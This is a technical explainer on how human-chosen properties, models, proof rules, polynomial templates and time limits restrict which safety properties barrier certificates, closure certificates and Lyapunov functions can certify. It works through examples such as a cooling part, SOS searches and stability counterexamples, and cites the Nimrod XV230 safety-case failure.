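# How human-chosen templates limit which safety properties can be certified

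## What is a safety certificate, and which parts of it do people choose?

A safety certificate is a mathematical object, usually a function or a logical formula, that proves a system never does some specified bad thing. Control engineers look for certificates for aircraft, power grids and robots, and computer scientists do the same for programs and, more recently, neural networks. A certificate covers all of a system's infinitely many possible runs, whereas testing checks them one at a time.

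Computers now do much of the work of finding and checking proofs, but people still decide what counts as unsafe, how to describe the system, what form the proof may take and how long the computer may search. These decisions can leave a safe system without a proof, or lead to a correct proof that doesn't cover what later goes wrong.

### Systems, runs and safety properties

A *state* is a full description of a system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car or the values of all the variables in a program. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) defines a discrete-time *system* by a set of states, a set of initial states and a rule f for getting from one state to the next. In the simplest case, f gives exactly one next state, so x(t+1) = f(x(t)). A *run* is the infinite sequence of states produced by starting in an initial state and applying f forever.

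*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property when all its runs are in the set. A *safety property* rules out a "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable moment and can't be repaired afterwards. More precisely, every run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch that no continuation could make acceptable. "Two programs never write to the same file at once" is a safety property. "The program eventually finishes" is a *liveness property*, because however long the program has been running, it might still finish. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Certifying safety alone therefore leaves out liveness, so a robot that never moves could be certified for many safety properties.

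The most common safety property is that no run ever enters a given set of unsafe states. The *specification* is the formal statement of the property in a language the proof tool accepts.

### Proof by induction

Nobody can follow infinitely many runs for infinitely many steps, so the proof uses induction. An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no step of the system leaves. Every run therefore starts in the set and stays there. If the set contains no unsafe state, we can conclude that the system is safe without working out exactly which states the runs reach.

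A *barrier certificate* describes such a set by means of a function. The method goes back to a 2004 paper by Prajna and Jadbabaie on systems that move in continuous time. In the discrete version that Murali and colleagues use, a function B from states to real numbers is a barrier certificate when it meets these conditions:

- Start condition: B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- Unsafe condition: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
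- Step condition: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The states where B is zero or negative then form an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state. A *proof rule* is a list of conditions like this one, together with the theorem that they imply the property. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) gives a continuous-time rule with the same start and unsafe conditions, but it replaces the step condition with the requirement that B never increase as the system moves.

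As a small example, let x be the temperature of a cooling machine part above its surroundings, and suppose it halves at every step, so x(t+1) = x(t)/2. The states are all real numbers, the initial states are the interval from 0 to 1, and the unsafe states are those with x > 2. The candidate certificate is B(x) = x − 1.5.

On the initial states, B is largest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5, so the start condition holds. When x is above 2, B is above 0.5, so the unsafe condition holds. For the step condition, suppose B(x) ≤ 0, which means x ≤ 1.5. The next temperature is then at most 0.75, where B is at most −0.75. All the conditions hold, so no run gets above 1.5 and none reaches the unsafe states above 2.

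The invariant is larger than necessary, since it contains every number up to 1.5, including all the negative ones, while runs never leave the interval from 0 to 1. The proof is still valid, and this slack often makes a proof feasible, because a simple set that is too large is easier to check than a complicated one that fits exactly.

An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or other data has a solution, can do the same check automatically. The user has it search for a counterexample to each condition: an x between 0 and 1 with x > 1.5, an x above 2 with x ≤ 1.5, and an x with x ≤ 1.5 and x/2 > 1.5, which would require x > 3. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" each time, so the certificate is valid. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) automates the search for B with a loop around such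 a solver. A learning program proposes a function, the solver searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions, and the learning program uses any such state to make its next proposal.

### The choices behind the example

Very little of this came from the machine part itself. Someone had to choose a language for the property, here sets of forbidden states, and set the limit at 2. A set of forbidden temperatures for one part can't express a claim that compares two runs, such as "the hotter of two parts always stays hotter". The languages people use to specify neural networks also can't express some properties.

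People also choose the model. The formula x/2 describes the part and its surroundings together. It implies that the part loses exactly half of its excess heat at every step and that nothing ever warms it again.

People also choose the proof rule, although it looks like pure mathematics. *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) uses a stricter step condition, which requires B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) in every state. Under that rule x − 1.5 is no longer a certificate, because B rises from −2.5 to −2 when the temperature goes from −1 to −0.5. No run that starts between 0 and 1 ever visits −1, but the rule covers every state in the model. No other straight-line function works either. If B(x) = ax + b, the strict condition requires ax/2 ≤ ax for both positive and negative x, so a must be 0. Removing the negative numbers from the set of states makes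 the proof work again, as does switching to a curved function such as x² − 2.25, which meets all the conditions on the whole line. The choices of rule, state set and function therefore depend on one another.

Researchers have also loosened the rule. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) builds on a version in which B may rise by a small amount ε in a single step, provided that after k steps it is no higher than it was before. B must then exceed (k − 1)ε on the unsafe states, which leaves room for the temporary rise. Another relaxation, in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025), uses several functions together in place of one. Looser conditions admit more certificates but can be harder to check, so *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) seeks a condition that admits more expressive certificates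 and that a computer can still check effectively.

The *template* is the family of functions to search, with some parameters left open. For the cooling part, a natural template is x − c. The start condition requires c ≥ 1, the unsafe condition requires c ≤ 2, and the step condition holds for any c ≥ 0, so every c from 1 to 2 gives a valid certificate. For harder systems, the traditional template is a polynomial of fixed degree, but Edwards and colleagues use small neural networks.

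Finally, people choose the checking tool and its time limit. Edwards and colleagues usually allow 25 rounds of proposing and checking, or 100 when the certificate consists of two functions, and count the run as a failure after that. They attempted each benchmark problem ten times. On one, five attempts failed and five produced a valid certificate, although the attempts differed only in their random starting weights and sample points. A time limit can matter just as much. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that whoever proposes a benchmark for this annual competition between neural-network verifiers also sets its time limits. One benchmark concerns networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Its properties originally took anything from seconds to days to verify, and some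 runs never finished. In 2026 each property got 116 seconds so that the whole set would fit into six hours.

### Sound but not complete

A method is *sound* if everything it certifies is true of the model it was given, and *complete* if it can certify everything that is true within the stated class of problems. Edwards and colleagues say that their method is sound but not complete, and that we can conclude nothing about the system when the method finds no certificate.

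Murali and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate, even under the strict step condition, so for these systems the barrier rule itself does not cause the problem above. Let B be 0 on every state that some run reaches and 1 everywhere else. Then B is 0 on the initial states, which are reachable, and 1 on the unsafe states, which are not. A step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, so B never rises. For the cooling part, B is 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 1 everywhere else.

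Writing the function down requires already knowing which states the system can reach, which was the original question. A template makes the search possible by restricting it to functions that a computer can handle, but the certificate that the theorem guarantees may not be one of them.

### Failed search and omission

Suppose an engineer chooses the constant functions B(x) = c as the template for the cooling part. The start condition requires c ≤ 0 and the unsafe condition requires c > 0, so no constant works. The part is still safe, and a slightly richer family of functions contains one that proves it. In a *failed search* like this one, the system is safe, but the tool finds no certificate and reports failure or "unknown". The search can take a lot of time and computation, but the engineer knows it failed and can try another template, another rule or a longer time limit.

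Suppose we have the good certificate, x − 1.5, but the real part sits next to a motor that adds some heat d at every step, so its true behaviour is x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + d. With d = 1.2, a part that starts at 1 goes to 1.7 and then to 2.05, past the limit in two steps. The proof is correct, but none of the formulas given to the solver include the motor's heat, so a better solver or a longer time limit would only have confirmed the result. We call this an *omission*, meaning that the proof succeeds but the behaviour of concern lies outside what people stated or modelled, and nothing warns the user.

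The remedy is to put the disturbance into the model. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) defines robust safety as avoiding the unsafe states from every initial state and under every admissible sequence of inputs, and its barrier conditions must hold for all those inputs. If the motor can add anything from 0 up to some maximum D, the step condition for the template x − c becomes c/2 + D ≤ c, or c ≥ 2D. The old certificate still works if D is at most 0.75. For D between 0.75 and 1 it fails, but x − 2 works. Above 1 no certificate exists, because the part can overheat. With the disturbance in the model, a tool can report the problem. But the guarantee covers only the stated range, so if an engineer enters D = 0.5 for a motor that adds 1.2, the part will overheat even though the proof is valid for the model.

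Broadly, searches fail because of the proof rule, the template or the tool, while omissions come from the property and the model. But a failed search can lead to an omission, because people who cannot get a proof for the system they have are tempted to change the system on paper. The competition report contains a harmless example. Some databases use a "learned index", a tree of neural networks in which a first-stage network selects the one that will answer at the second stage. Ladner and colleagues report that this switch is difficult or impossible for current verifiers to handle, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to stand in for the tree. That is reasonable for a contest between verifiers. If a company did the same with a product, it would replace a failed search with a possible omission, because the proof would be about a network that nobody runs.

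### How a failed search drops out of sight

A failed search serves as a warning only if people hear about it, and the selection of test problems can prevent that. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) compares a new verifier, VeriStable, with others on a collection of 713 problems. The researchers excluded 133 of these because no verifier in the study or in the annual competition had found either a proof or a counterexample. VeriStable settled 576 of the remaining 580, which is 99 per cent of those but 81 per cent of all 713. The paper discloses the exclusion and gives a fair reason for it, since a problem that defeats every tool doesn't help rank them. But a reader who wants to know how often verification succeeds needs the lower figure. Even that figure depends on how the 713 were chosen, because the researchers had also removed problems from one of the benchmarks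 for being too easy.

The competition keeps such problems and scores a timeout or an "unknown" as 0, while a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when a verifier scores 0, the network may be safe but unproven, or unsafe with a counterexample that nobody has found. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses part of this problem with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any verifier that claims to prove them safe is wrong. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs problems whose property is mathematically proven to hold, so every "unknown" on them is a failed search.

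Something similar can happen with a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. On 2 September 2006 the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the official review of the loss, which criticised the aircraft's safety case. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the review called the work on it an "archaeological" exercise, in which the task was to collect old documents showing that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of further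 work. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer at the handover meetings in 2004. A hazard marked "Open", like a verifier's "unknown", means that the question is unresolved, but the customer accepted the safety case believing that the work was complete.

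## Which safe dynamical systems do polynomial certificates miss?

Every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate, but the one in the existence proof is 0 on the reachable states and 1 everywhere else. No polynomial has such a jump, and automated searches commonly cover only polynomials. Whether a safe system has a polynomial certificate depends largely on whether its states stay in a bounded region and how far its runs stay from the unsafe states.

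### What exists before anyone picks a template

Many physical systems move in continuous time. A differential equation x′ = f(x) gives the velocity f(x) at every state x, and the step condition becomes a limit on ∇B(x)·f(x), the rate at which B changes along a run. B must therefore be differentiable, which rules out the 0-or-1 function. Continuous time requires its own *converse theorem*, a theorem that if a system is safe, then a certificate exists.

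Prajna and Rantzer proved such a theorem in 2005, but only for systems where some smooth function strictly decreases along every run. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, point out that this condition excludes any system with a limit cycle, a closed loop that the system keeps going round. A function can't decrease all the way round a loop and return to its starting value.

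Ratschan (2018), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proves without that assumption that every *robustly safe* smooth differential equation has a barrier certificate, provided that the set of safe states is bounded and the closures of the initial and unsafe sets do not intersect. A system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, no run reaches the unsafe set even when the velocity is off by up to ε at every moment.

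The proof starts with the set V of all states that the disturbed runs can reach. An undisturbed run crosses the edge of V at most once, because if it crossed twice, a small disturbance could steer some run from inside V to outside, which contradicts the definition of V. Every state near the edge therefore has a unique crossing time, and the barrier B is the negative of the time since crossing, so it falls by one unit per unit of time. Ratschan shows that this function is continuous and then smooths it with a classical approximation theorem.

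The smoothed barrier meets its conditions with a margin. It stays bounded away from zero on the initial and unsafe sets, and it strictly decreases along trajectories near its zero level. On a bounded region, polynomials can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives arbitrarily closely, so a polynomial of high enough degree also meets the conditions. Every robustly safe system on a bounded region therefore has a polynomial certificate, but this argument doesn't establish how high the degree must be.

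Without a margin, even a continuous barrier may not exist. Maghenem and Sanfelice give the example of a system in the plane whose state rotates about the origin while its distance r from the origin grows at a rate proportional to r² sin²(1/r). This rate is zero on the circles of radius 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, so runs that start on these circles stay on them. Between neighbouring circles, runs spiral outwards. The origin is the only initial state, and every other state is unsafe. The system is safe because a run that starts at the origin never moves.

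Suppose some continuous B never increases along a run. Then B is constant on each circle, and no higher on a circle than on the next one in. Since B is continuous and the circles shrink towards the origin, B must be at least as high at the origin as on every circle. But the start condition requires B ≤ 0 at the origin and the unsafe condition requires B > 0 on the circles, so no such B exists. This matters little to an engineer, since the slightest disturbance would carry this system into the unsafe set anyway.

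Maghenem and Sanfelice show that if barriers may depend on time, then under mild conditions one exists exactly when the system is safe. Their barrier B(t, x) is the smallest distance to the initial set found by running the system backwards from x for a time t. But evaluating B means solving the system's equation, which barrier certificates were meant to avoid. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, note that most of the literature uses barriers that don't depend on time, and that the most general conditions under which a safe set has one remain an open problem. They also show that if a safe set is bounded and has a regular boundary, any smooth function that describes the set will serve as a barrier under their rule. For an unbounded set, one function may serve while another that describes the same set does not.

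### How a computer searches for a polynomial

If an engineer picks a polynomial B of degree 4 in two variables, the search treats its 15 coefficients as unknowns. Each barrier condition requires a polynomial to be non-negative on a set: −B on the initial set, B minus a small constant on the unsafe set, and a third expression for the step. According to Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, even checking whether one polynomial of degree 4 is non-negative is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that stays fast as the number of variables grows.

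The usual workaround is to require a stronger condition that computers can check quickly. A polynomial is a *sum of squares* (SOS) if it equals q₁² + q₂² + … for some polynomials q₁, q₂, …, so it is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1. To find such a form, the computer writes the polynomial as m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) lists the monomials, here 1 and x, and Q is a symmetric matrix, here with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. Matching coefficients gives linear equations between the entries of Q and the unknown coefficients of B. Finding a positive semidefinite Q and coefficients of B that satisfy these equations is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

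The conditions concern particular sets, whereas a sum of squares is non-negative everywhere. The search bridges this gap with multipliers. If inequalities g₁(x) ≥ 0, g₂(x) ≥ 0 and so on describe the initial set, the computer looks for an identity

−B = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

in which every σ is a sum of squares. Wherever all the g's are non-negative, so is the right-hand side. For the cooling part from the previous section, with B(x) = x − 1.5, the inequalities x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 describe the initial states, and −B = 0.5 + 1·(1 − x) proves the start condition. On the unsafe states, B = 0.5 + 1·(x − 2) does the same.

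The step condition is harder, because it has the form "if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0". Murali and colleagues note that an SOS program can't express this directly. People replace it with the inequality B(f(x)) ≤ τB(x), where τ ≥ 0 is a number they fix beforehand. With τ = 1, this is the strict rule that no useful straight-line function satisfies for the cooling part. With τ = ½, the function x − 1.5 passes, since ½B(x) − B(x/2) is always 0.75. Whether the search succeeds therefore depends on the choice of τ, which has nothing to do with the machine. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar number λ in continuous time, where the condition is ∇B·f ≤ λB.

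Wu and colleagues also explain how restrictive it is to require multipliers on bounded sets. Putinar's theorem guarantees that every polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitably described bounded set can be written in the form above. So if a polynomial barrier exists there, suitable multipliers exist too, up to an arbitrarily small tolerance, though they may need a high degree. Ahmadi and Parrilo describe the known degree bounds for related theorems as typically exponential and not very encouraging in practice.

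### When the degree is too low

In *Closure Certificates*, Murali and colleagues give a small example. The initial states are 1, 3 and 5, and the unsafe states are 2 and 4. Every state moves to 0 and stays there, so the system is safe. A barrier B must satisfy B ≤ 0 at 1, 3 and 5, and B > 0 at 2 and 4.

The signs at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 therefore run minus, plus, minus, plus, minus. A polynomial with this pattern has a root from 1 up to 2, a root between 4 and 5, and at least two between 2 and 4, counting a double root at 3 as two. That makes at least four, so the degree must be at least 4. Murali and colleagues use the example to rule out degree 2, and the full count rules out degree 3 as well. Degree 4 is enough. The polynomial

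B(x) = −(x − 1.5)(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 4.5)

equals about −6.56 at 1 and 5, −0.56 at 3, and 0.94 at 2 and 4. At 0 it is about −59, and since every step leads to 0, the step condition holds.

The polynomial has to wind between the states because it must separate all the initial states from all the unsafe ones. A *closure certificate* describes where runs can go instead. It is a function T of two states, with T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever the system can get from x to y, and it has to meet these conditions for some ξ > 0:

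- T(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- If T(f(x), y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.
- T(x, y) ≤ −ξ whenever x is initial and y is unsafe.

By induction, T is non-negative for every pair of an initial state and a later state on its run, so the later state can't be unsafe. In the example, T(x, y) = −y works. Every step leads to 0, so T is 0 for each step. The second condition holds because T doesn't depend on x. When y is unsafe, T is negative (−2 or −4). The conditions cover only states reached after at least one step, so the user also has to check that no initial state is unsafe.

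The example extends to any degree. For each degree d, Murali and colleagues take the initial states 1, 3, …, 2d + 1 and the unsafe states 2, 4, …, 2d + 2, and again send every state to 0. No polynomial barrier of degree d exists, although −y still works. Each system has a polynomial barrier of some higher degree, so the limitation is that no fixed degree is enough for all of them.

The alternating states are artificial, and treating the first step separately could avoid the problem, because once every run is at 0, the line B(x) = x − 1 separates 0 from 2 and 4. The same paper has a more realistic example, an oscillator model whose phase x lies between 0 and 2π. The initial phases range from 4π/9 to 5π/9 and the unsafe ones from 7π/9 to 8π/9. The researchers found the linear closure certificate T(x, y) = 10 − 4.094y in about ten minutes, but their linear program for a linear barrier had no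 solution.

Straight lines failed in that comparison because of the stricter step condition, not because they are too simple. The line B(x) = 4.094x − 10, which is the closure certificate with its sign reversed, is a valid barrier. It is negative on the initial phases and positive on the unsafe ones. The first closure condition guarantees that B is at most 0 after every step, so B also meets the original "if … then" step condition. A linear program can't contain that condition, and the common replacement is B(f(x)) ≤ B(x). For a rising straight line, this replacement requires the phase never to increase, but the phase jumps from 0 to about 1.69.

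### When no degree is high enough

The clearest examples of systems with no polynomial certificate of any degree concern stability. A system is *globally asymptotically stable* at the origin if runs that start close to the origin stay close and every run converges to it. The standard certificate for this is a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, unbounded far away and strictly decreasing along every run. Runs can never leave the region where V is below a given level, so a Lyapunov function provides a family of nested barriers.

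Ahmadi and Parrilo present a strikingly simple system, which they found with Miroslav Krstic:

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

The function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that the system is stable. The rate of change of V is −2(y² − sy + s), where s = x²/(1 + x²). This is negative everywhere except at the origin because s is less than 1.

No polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) shows this with a short argument from the exact solution. A run that starts at (k, αk), with k and α above 1, reaches the point (e^(α(k−1)), α) after time log k. For k = 10 and α = 2, the run starts at (10, 20) and reaches x ≈ 66 million, y = 2 about 2.3 time units later, before returning to the origin. A Lyapunov function must be lower at the second point than at the first. But as k grows, a polynomial's value grows only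 like a power of k at the first point and exponentially at the second, so it eventually violates this condition. The logarithm avoids the problem by compressing large values of x. Ahmadi and El Khadir also use the argument to exclude every rational function (a ratio of two polynomials).

This failure happens far from the origin. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) points out that the same system has a quadratic Lyapunov function close to the origin. More generally, polynomials suffice on a bounded region if runs approach the equilibrium exponentially fast. The paper also gives a degree-seven system with no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a small neighbourhood of the origin, although the rational function (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²) proves that the system is stable.

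Some stable *homogeneous* polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, although Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that they all do. In a homogeneous system, every term on the right-hand side has the same degree, so the behaviour on the unit circle or sphere determines the behaviour everywhere. Ahmadi and Parrilo also proved that if such a system has a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function, an SOS search can find one, possibly of higher degree. If the conjecture had been true, increasing the degree would eventually have produced a proof for every stable homogeneous system.

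Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved it with this cubic system:

x′ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³
y′ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

In polar coordinates it becomes r′ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ) and θ′ = r². The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others. The outward stretches can multiply the distance by about 34, but the inward stretches win, and each full turn shrinks the distance by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. An explicit Lyapunov function keeps pace with the swings:

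H = (x² + y²) · exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)).

It decreases at the rate 2(x² + y²)H, so the system is stable.

To exclude polynomials of all degrees at once, Liu and Fitzsimmons look at the unit circle. Suppose P is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N that is positive away from the origin and never increases along a run. Let p(θ) be its value at angle θ on the circle, and let g = p′/(2Np), which is the relative rate at which p changes with the angle, divided by the degree. The requirement that P never increase becomes g ≤ 1 − 5 cos 2θ. Let w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g be the gap between the two sides, so that w ≥ 0. The proof compares how strongly these functions oscillate at the frequency of cos 2θ, as measured by their second Fourier coefficient:

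- The average of g round the circle is 0, because log p returns to its starting value, so the average of w is 1. No Fourier coefficient of a non-negative function exceeds its average in size, so the coefficient of w is at most 1.
- A factorisation theorem of Fejér and Riesz lets one write p as the squared size of a polynomial with at most N roots, all outside the unit disc. Each root contributes less than 1/N to the coefficient of g, which is therefore below 1 in size, whatever N is.
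- The sum of w and g is 1 − 5 cos 2θ, and its coefficient has size 5/2.

The first two coefficients sum to less than 2, not the required 5/2, so no such P exists. The argument doesn't depend on the degree of P, so searching higher degrees would not have helped. The result also rules out every Lyapunov function with a convergent power series at the origin, because the lowest-degree terms of the series would form such a P.

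The counterexample works for a range of coefficients. With a and b in place of 1 and 5 in the polar equation, the system is stable for every a > 0 and has no homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function whenever |b| ≥ 2(a + 1). Liu and Fitzsimmons found the original system with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro, which also produced first versions of the arguments. They formalised the main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check covers the system's stability, the function H and both non-existence results.

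A modest change of template recovers this case. The rational function

R = (x² + y²) · ((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵

is also a Lyapunov function for the system. Ahmadi and El Khadir had already proved that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a rational Lyapunov function whose denominator is a power of x² + y² (or of the corresponding sum in more variables), and that semidefinite programming can find one. But the degree of the numerator has no bound that depends only on the system's degree and number of variables.

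Even when a stable system has a polynomial Lyapunov function, a template of fixed degree can miss it. For any degree d, Ahmadi and Parrilo construct a stable cubic system in two variables that has a polynomial Lyapunov function, but none of degree d or lower. Their systems are close to one whose trajectories are all closed loops. A Lyapunov function for that limiting system would have to be constant along each loop, and no nonconstant polynomial is. The closer a stable system is to this limit, the higher the degree it needs. If the template contains only homogeneous polynomials, raising the degree can even eliminate every valid certificate. Another of their cubic systems has the Lyapunov function x⁴ + y⁴ but no homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 6.

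The mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm can decide stability for polynomial systems with rational coefficients, and conjectured that none can. For a fixed degree, Tarski's method decides in finite time whether a polynomial Lyapunov function exists. If every stable system had such a function, of a degree that could be computed from the system, Tarski's method would decide stability and Arnold's conjecture would be false. The counterexamples rule out this approach but leave Arnold's question open.

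These results are all about stability, and they don't show that any particular unsafe set lacks a polynomial barrier. For the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, with initial states |y| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |y| ≥ 2, B = y² − 2.25 is a barrier of degree 2 because it changes at the rate −2y². For the cubic system of Liu and Fitzsimmons, suppose the initial states are the disc of radius 1 and the unsafe states are everything beyond radius 200. H is below 149 on the disc and above 269 on the unsafe states, so H − 200 is a barrier with some margin, and on any bounded region some polynomial approximates it closely enough to be a barrier too. The stability results rule out a single polynomial that works at every scale, but a barrier only has to show that trajectories don't cross one boundary.

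### Valid polynomials that the search rejects

Sometimes the template contains a valid certificate and the SOS condition excludes it. Hilbert showed in 1888 that some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, but the first explicit example, due to Motzkin, came nearly 80 years later:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least the cube root of their product, which is x²y². If M were a sum of squares, the polynomials being squared could contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². The x²y² term would then come only from squares of multiples of xy, so its coefficient couldn't be negative, but in M it is −3.

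Ahmadi and Parrilo build a stable system in the plane on which V = ½(x² + y²) decreases at the rate M(x − 1, y − 1). Up to scaling, V is the only quadratic function that never increases along the system's runs. An SOS search over quadratics therefore finds no certificate, even though V proves that the system is stable. A search at degree 4 does find one. They also prove that raising the degree far enough always produces an SOS certificate for homogeneous systems that have a polynomial Lyapunov function, and for systems in the plane that have one and meet a mild extra condition.

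A search can also fail because no certificate of the chosen degree exists. In another example, a homogeneous system of degree seven in two variables, the software finds no Lyapunov function of degree 2, 4 or 6 but finds one of degree 8. A homogeneous polynomial in two variables is non-negative exactly when it is SOS, so no polynomial Lyapunov function of lower degree exists for this system. The software returns "infeasible" in both examples, so this equivalence is needed to tell them apart.

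For barriers, the guarantee from Putinar's theorem does not hold when the states are unbounded. Wu and colleagues give the system x′ = x on the whole line, with unsafe states x ≤ −1 and an initial set described by x³ ≥ 0. The function B(x) = −x is an obvious barrier. To confirm the start condition, the search must find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with x = σ₀ + x³σ₁. Setting x = 0 gives σ₀(0) = 0. A sum of squares that vanishes at 0 is divisible by x², so x² divides the right-hand side but not x. No such σ₀ and σ₁ exist, and the search misses this barrier.

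The set x³ ≥ 0 is the same as the set x ≥ 0. If the engineer had written it the second way, the identity x = 0 + x·1 would have certified the condition on the initial states. The two versions have the same system, initial states and template, and differ only in the formula for the initial states.

Wu and colleagues repair the method with *homogenisation*, which adds a variable to turn the unbounded problem into a bounded one. This gives the first complete SOS description of polynomial barriers on unbounded domains. They also extend the method to a class of non-polynomial barriers. In their tests, both approaches were more effective than the existing one and needed a comparable amount of computation.

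### Changing the proof rule instead of the template

Raising the polynomial's degree, the usual response to a failed search, can help very little. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates* shows this with a system whose next state is half the current one plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The states range from 0 to 3, with initial states from 2 to 2.3 and unsafe states from 1.6 to 1.9.

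In a system with noise, a barrier function B bounds the probability of staying safe. B must be non-negative everywhere, at most γ on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The system then stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − γ. The best lower bound that the researchers found rose from 0.00624 with polynomials of degree 3 to 0.108 with degree 6 and 0.389 with degree 10.

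The system is in fact almost perfectly safe. After one step, a run that starts at 2.3 is at 1.15 on average, nine standard deviations below the nearest unsafe state, and the chance of a deviation that large is about 1 in 10¹⁹. The next step takes it further away, and the paper treats a run as stopped once it would leave the interval from 0 to 3. The low figures therefore reflect the limits of the template. As in the example with alternating states, runs jump over the unsafe region, so B has to be low where they start, high in the unsafe region and low again where they land, a shape that low-degree polynomials fit poorly.

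The paper's *interpolation-inspired* certificates replace the single function with a chain B₀, B₁, and so on. Only B₀ has to be small on the initial states, but every function in the chain must be at least 1 on the unsafe ones. Each function's expected value after a step must stay below a chosen multiple of the previous function's value before the step. In the example, B₀ can slope down from the unsafe states to the initial ones, while B₁ slopes up from the landing states to the unsafe ones, so neither needs a hump. At least one function in the chain must still satisfy the original condition that its expected value never rises. The paper relaxes this condition too, by applying k-induction, the looser step condition from the previous section, to the expected value. It reports tighter bounds for this example with the new certificates.

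Which rule lowers the degree depends on the system. When the initial states are 1, 3 and 5 and the unsafe states are 2 and 4, the chain wouldn't lower it, because B₀ alone still has to be low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones. A linear closure certificate can prove that system safe.

A closure certificate takes more computation to find, however, because it is a function of two states and so has twice as many variables. For a degree-6 polynomial on a system with 10 state variables, the matrix Q in the SOS search has 286 rows for a barrier and 1,771 for a closure certificate. Murali and colleagues needed about ten minutes for the oscillator with one phase, and about an hour and fifty minutes for a version with two phases, where they stated safety as a temporal-logic formula. Richer templates can also make the final check the slowest step. The paper on k-inductive and interpolation-inspired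 certificates cites a case where researchers computed candidate certificates in about two minutes, but the SMT solver z3 had not finished verifying them when it reached its six-hour limit.

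## Which true facts about programs do invariant templates miss?

A computer program moves from state to state in discrete steps, so an inductive invariant can prove it safe, as one did for the cooling machine part. People who verify programs usually write the invariant as a formula over the program's variables. A fact that one template misses may be easy to prove with another. But for some safe programs, every invariant that proves safety is a set whose membership no algorithm can decide, so none of the usual templates can prove them safe.

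### The loop invariant

Loops cause most of the difficulty. A proof can cover the rest of a program line by line, but a loop may repeat any number of times. An inductive invariant for the loop, called a *loop invariant*, solves this problem.

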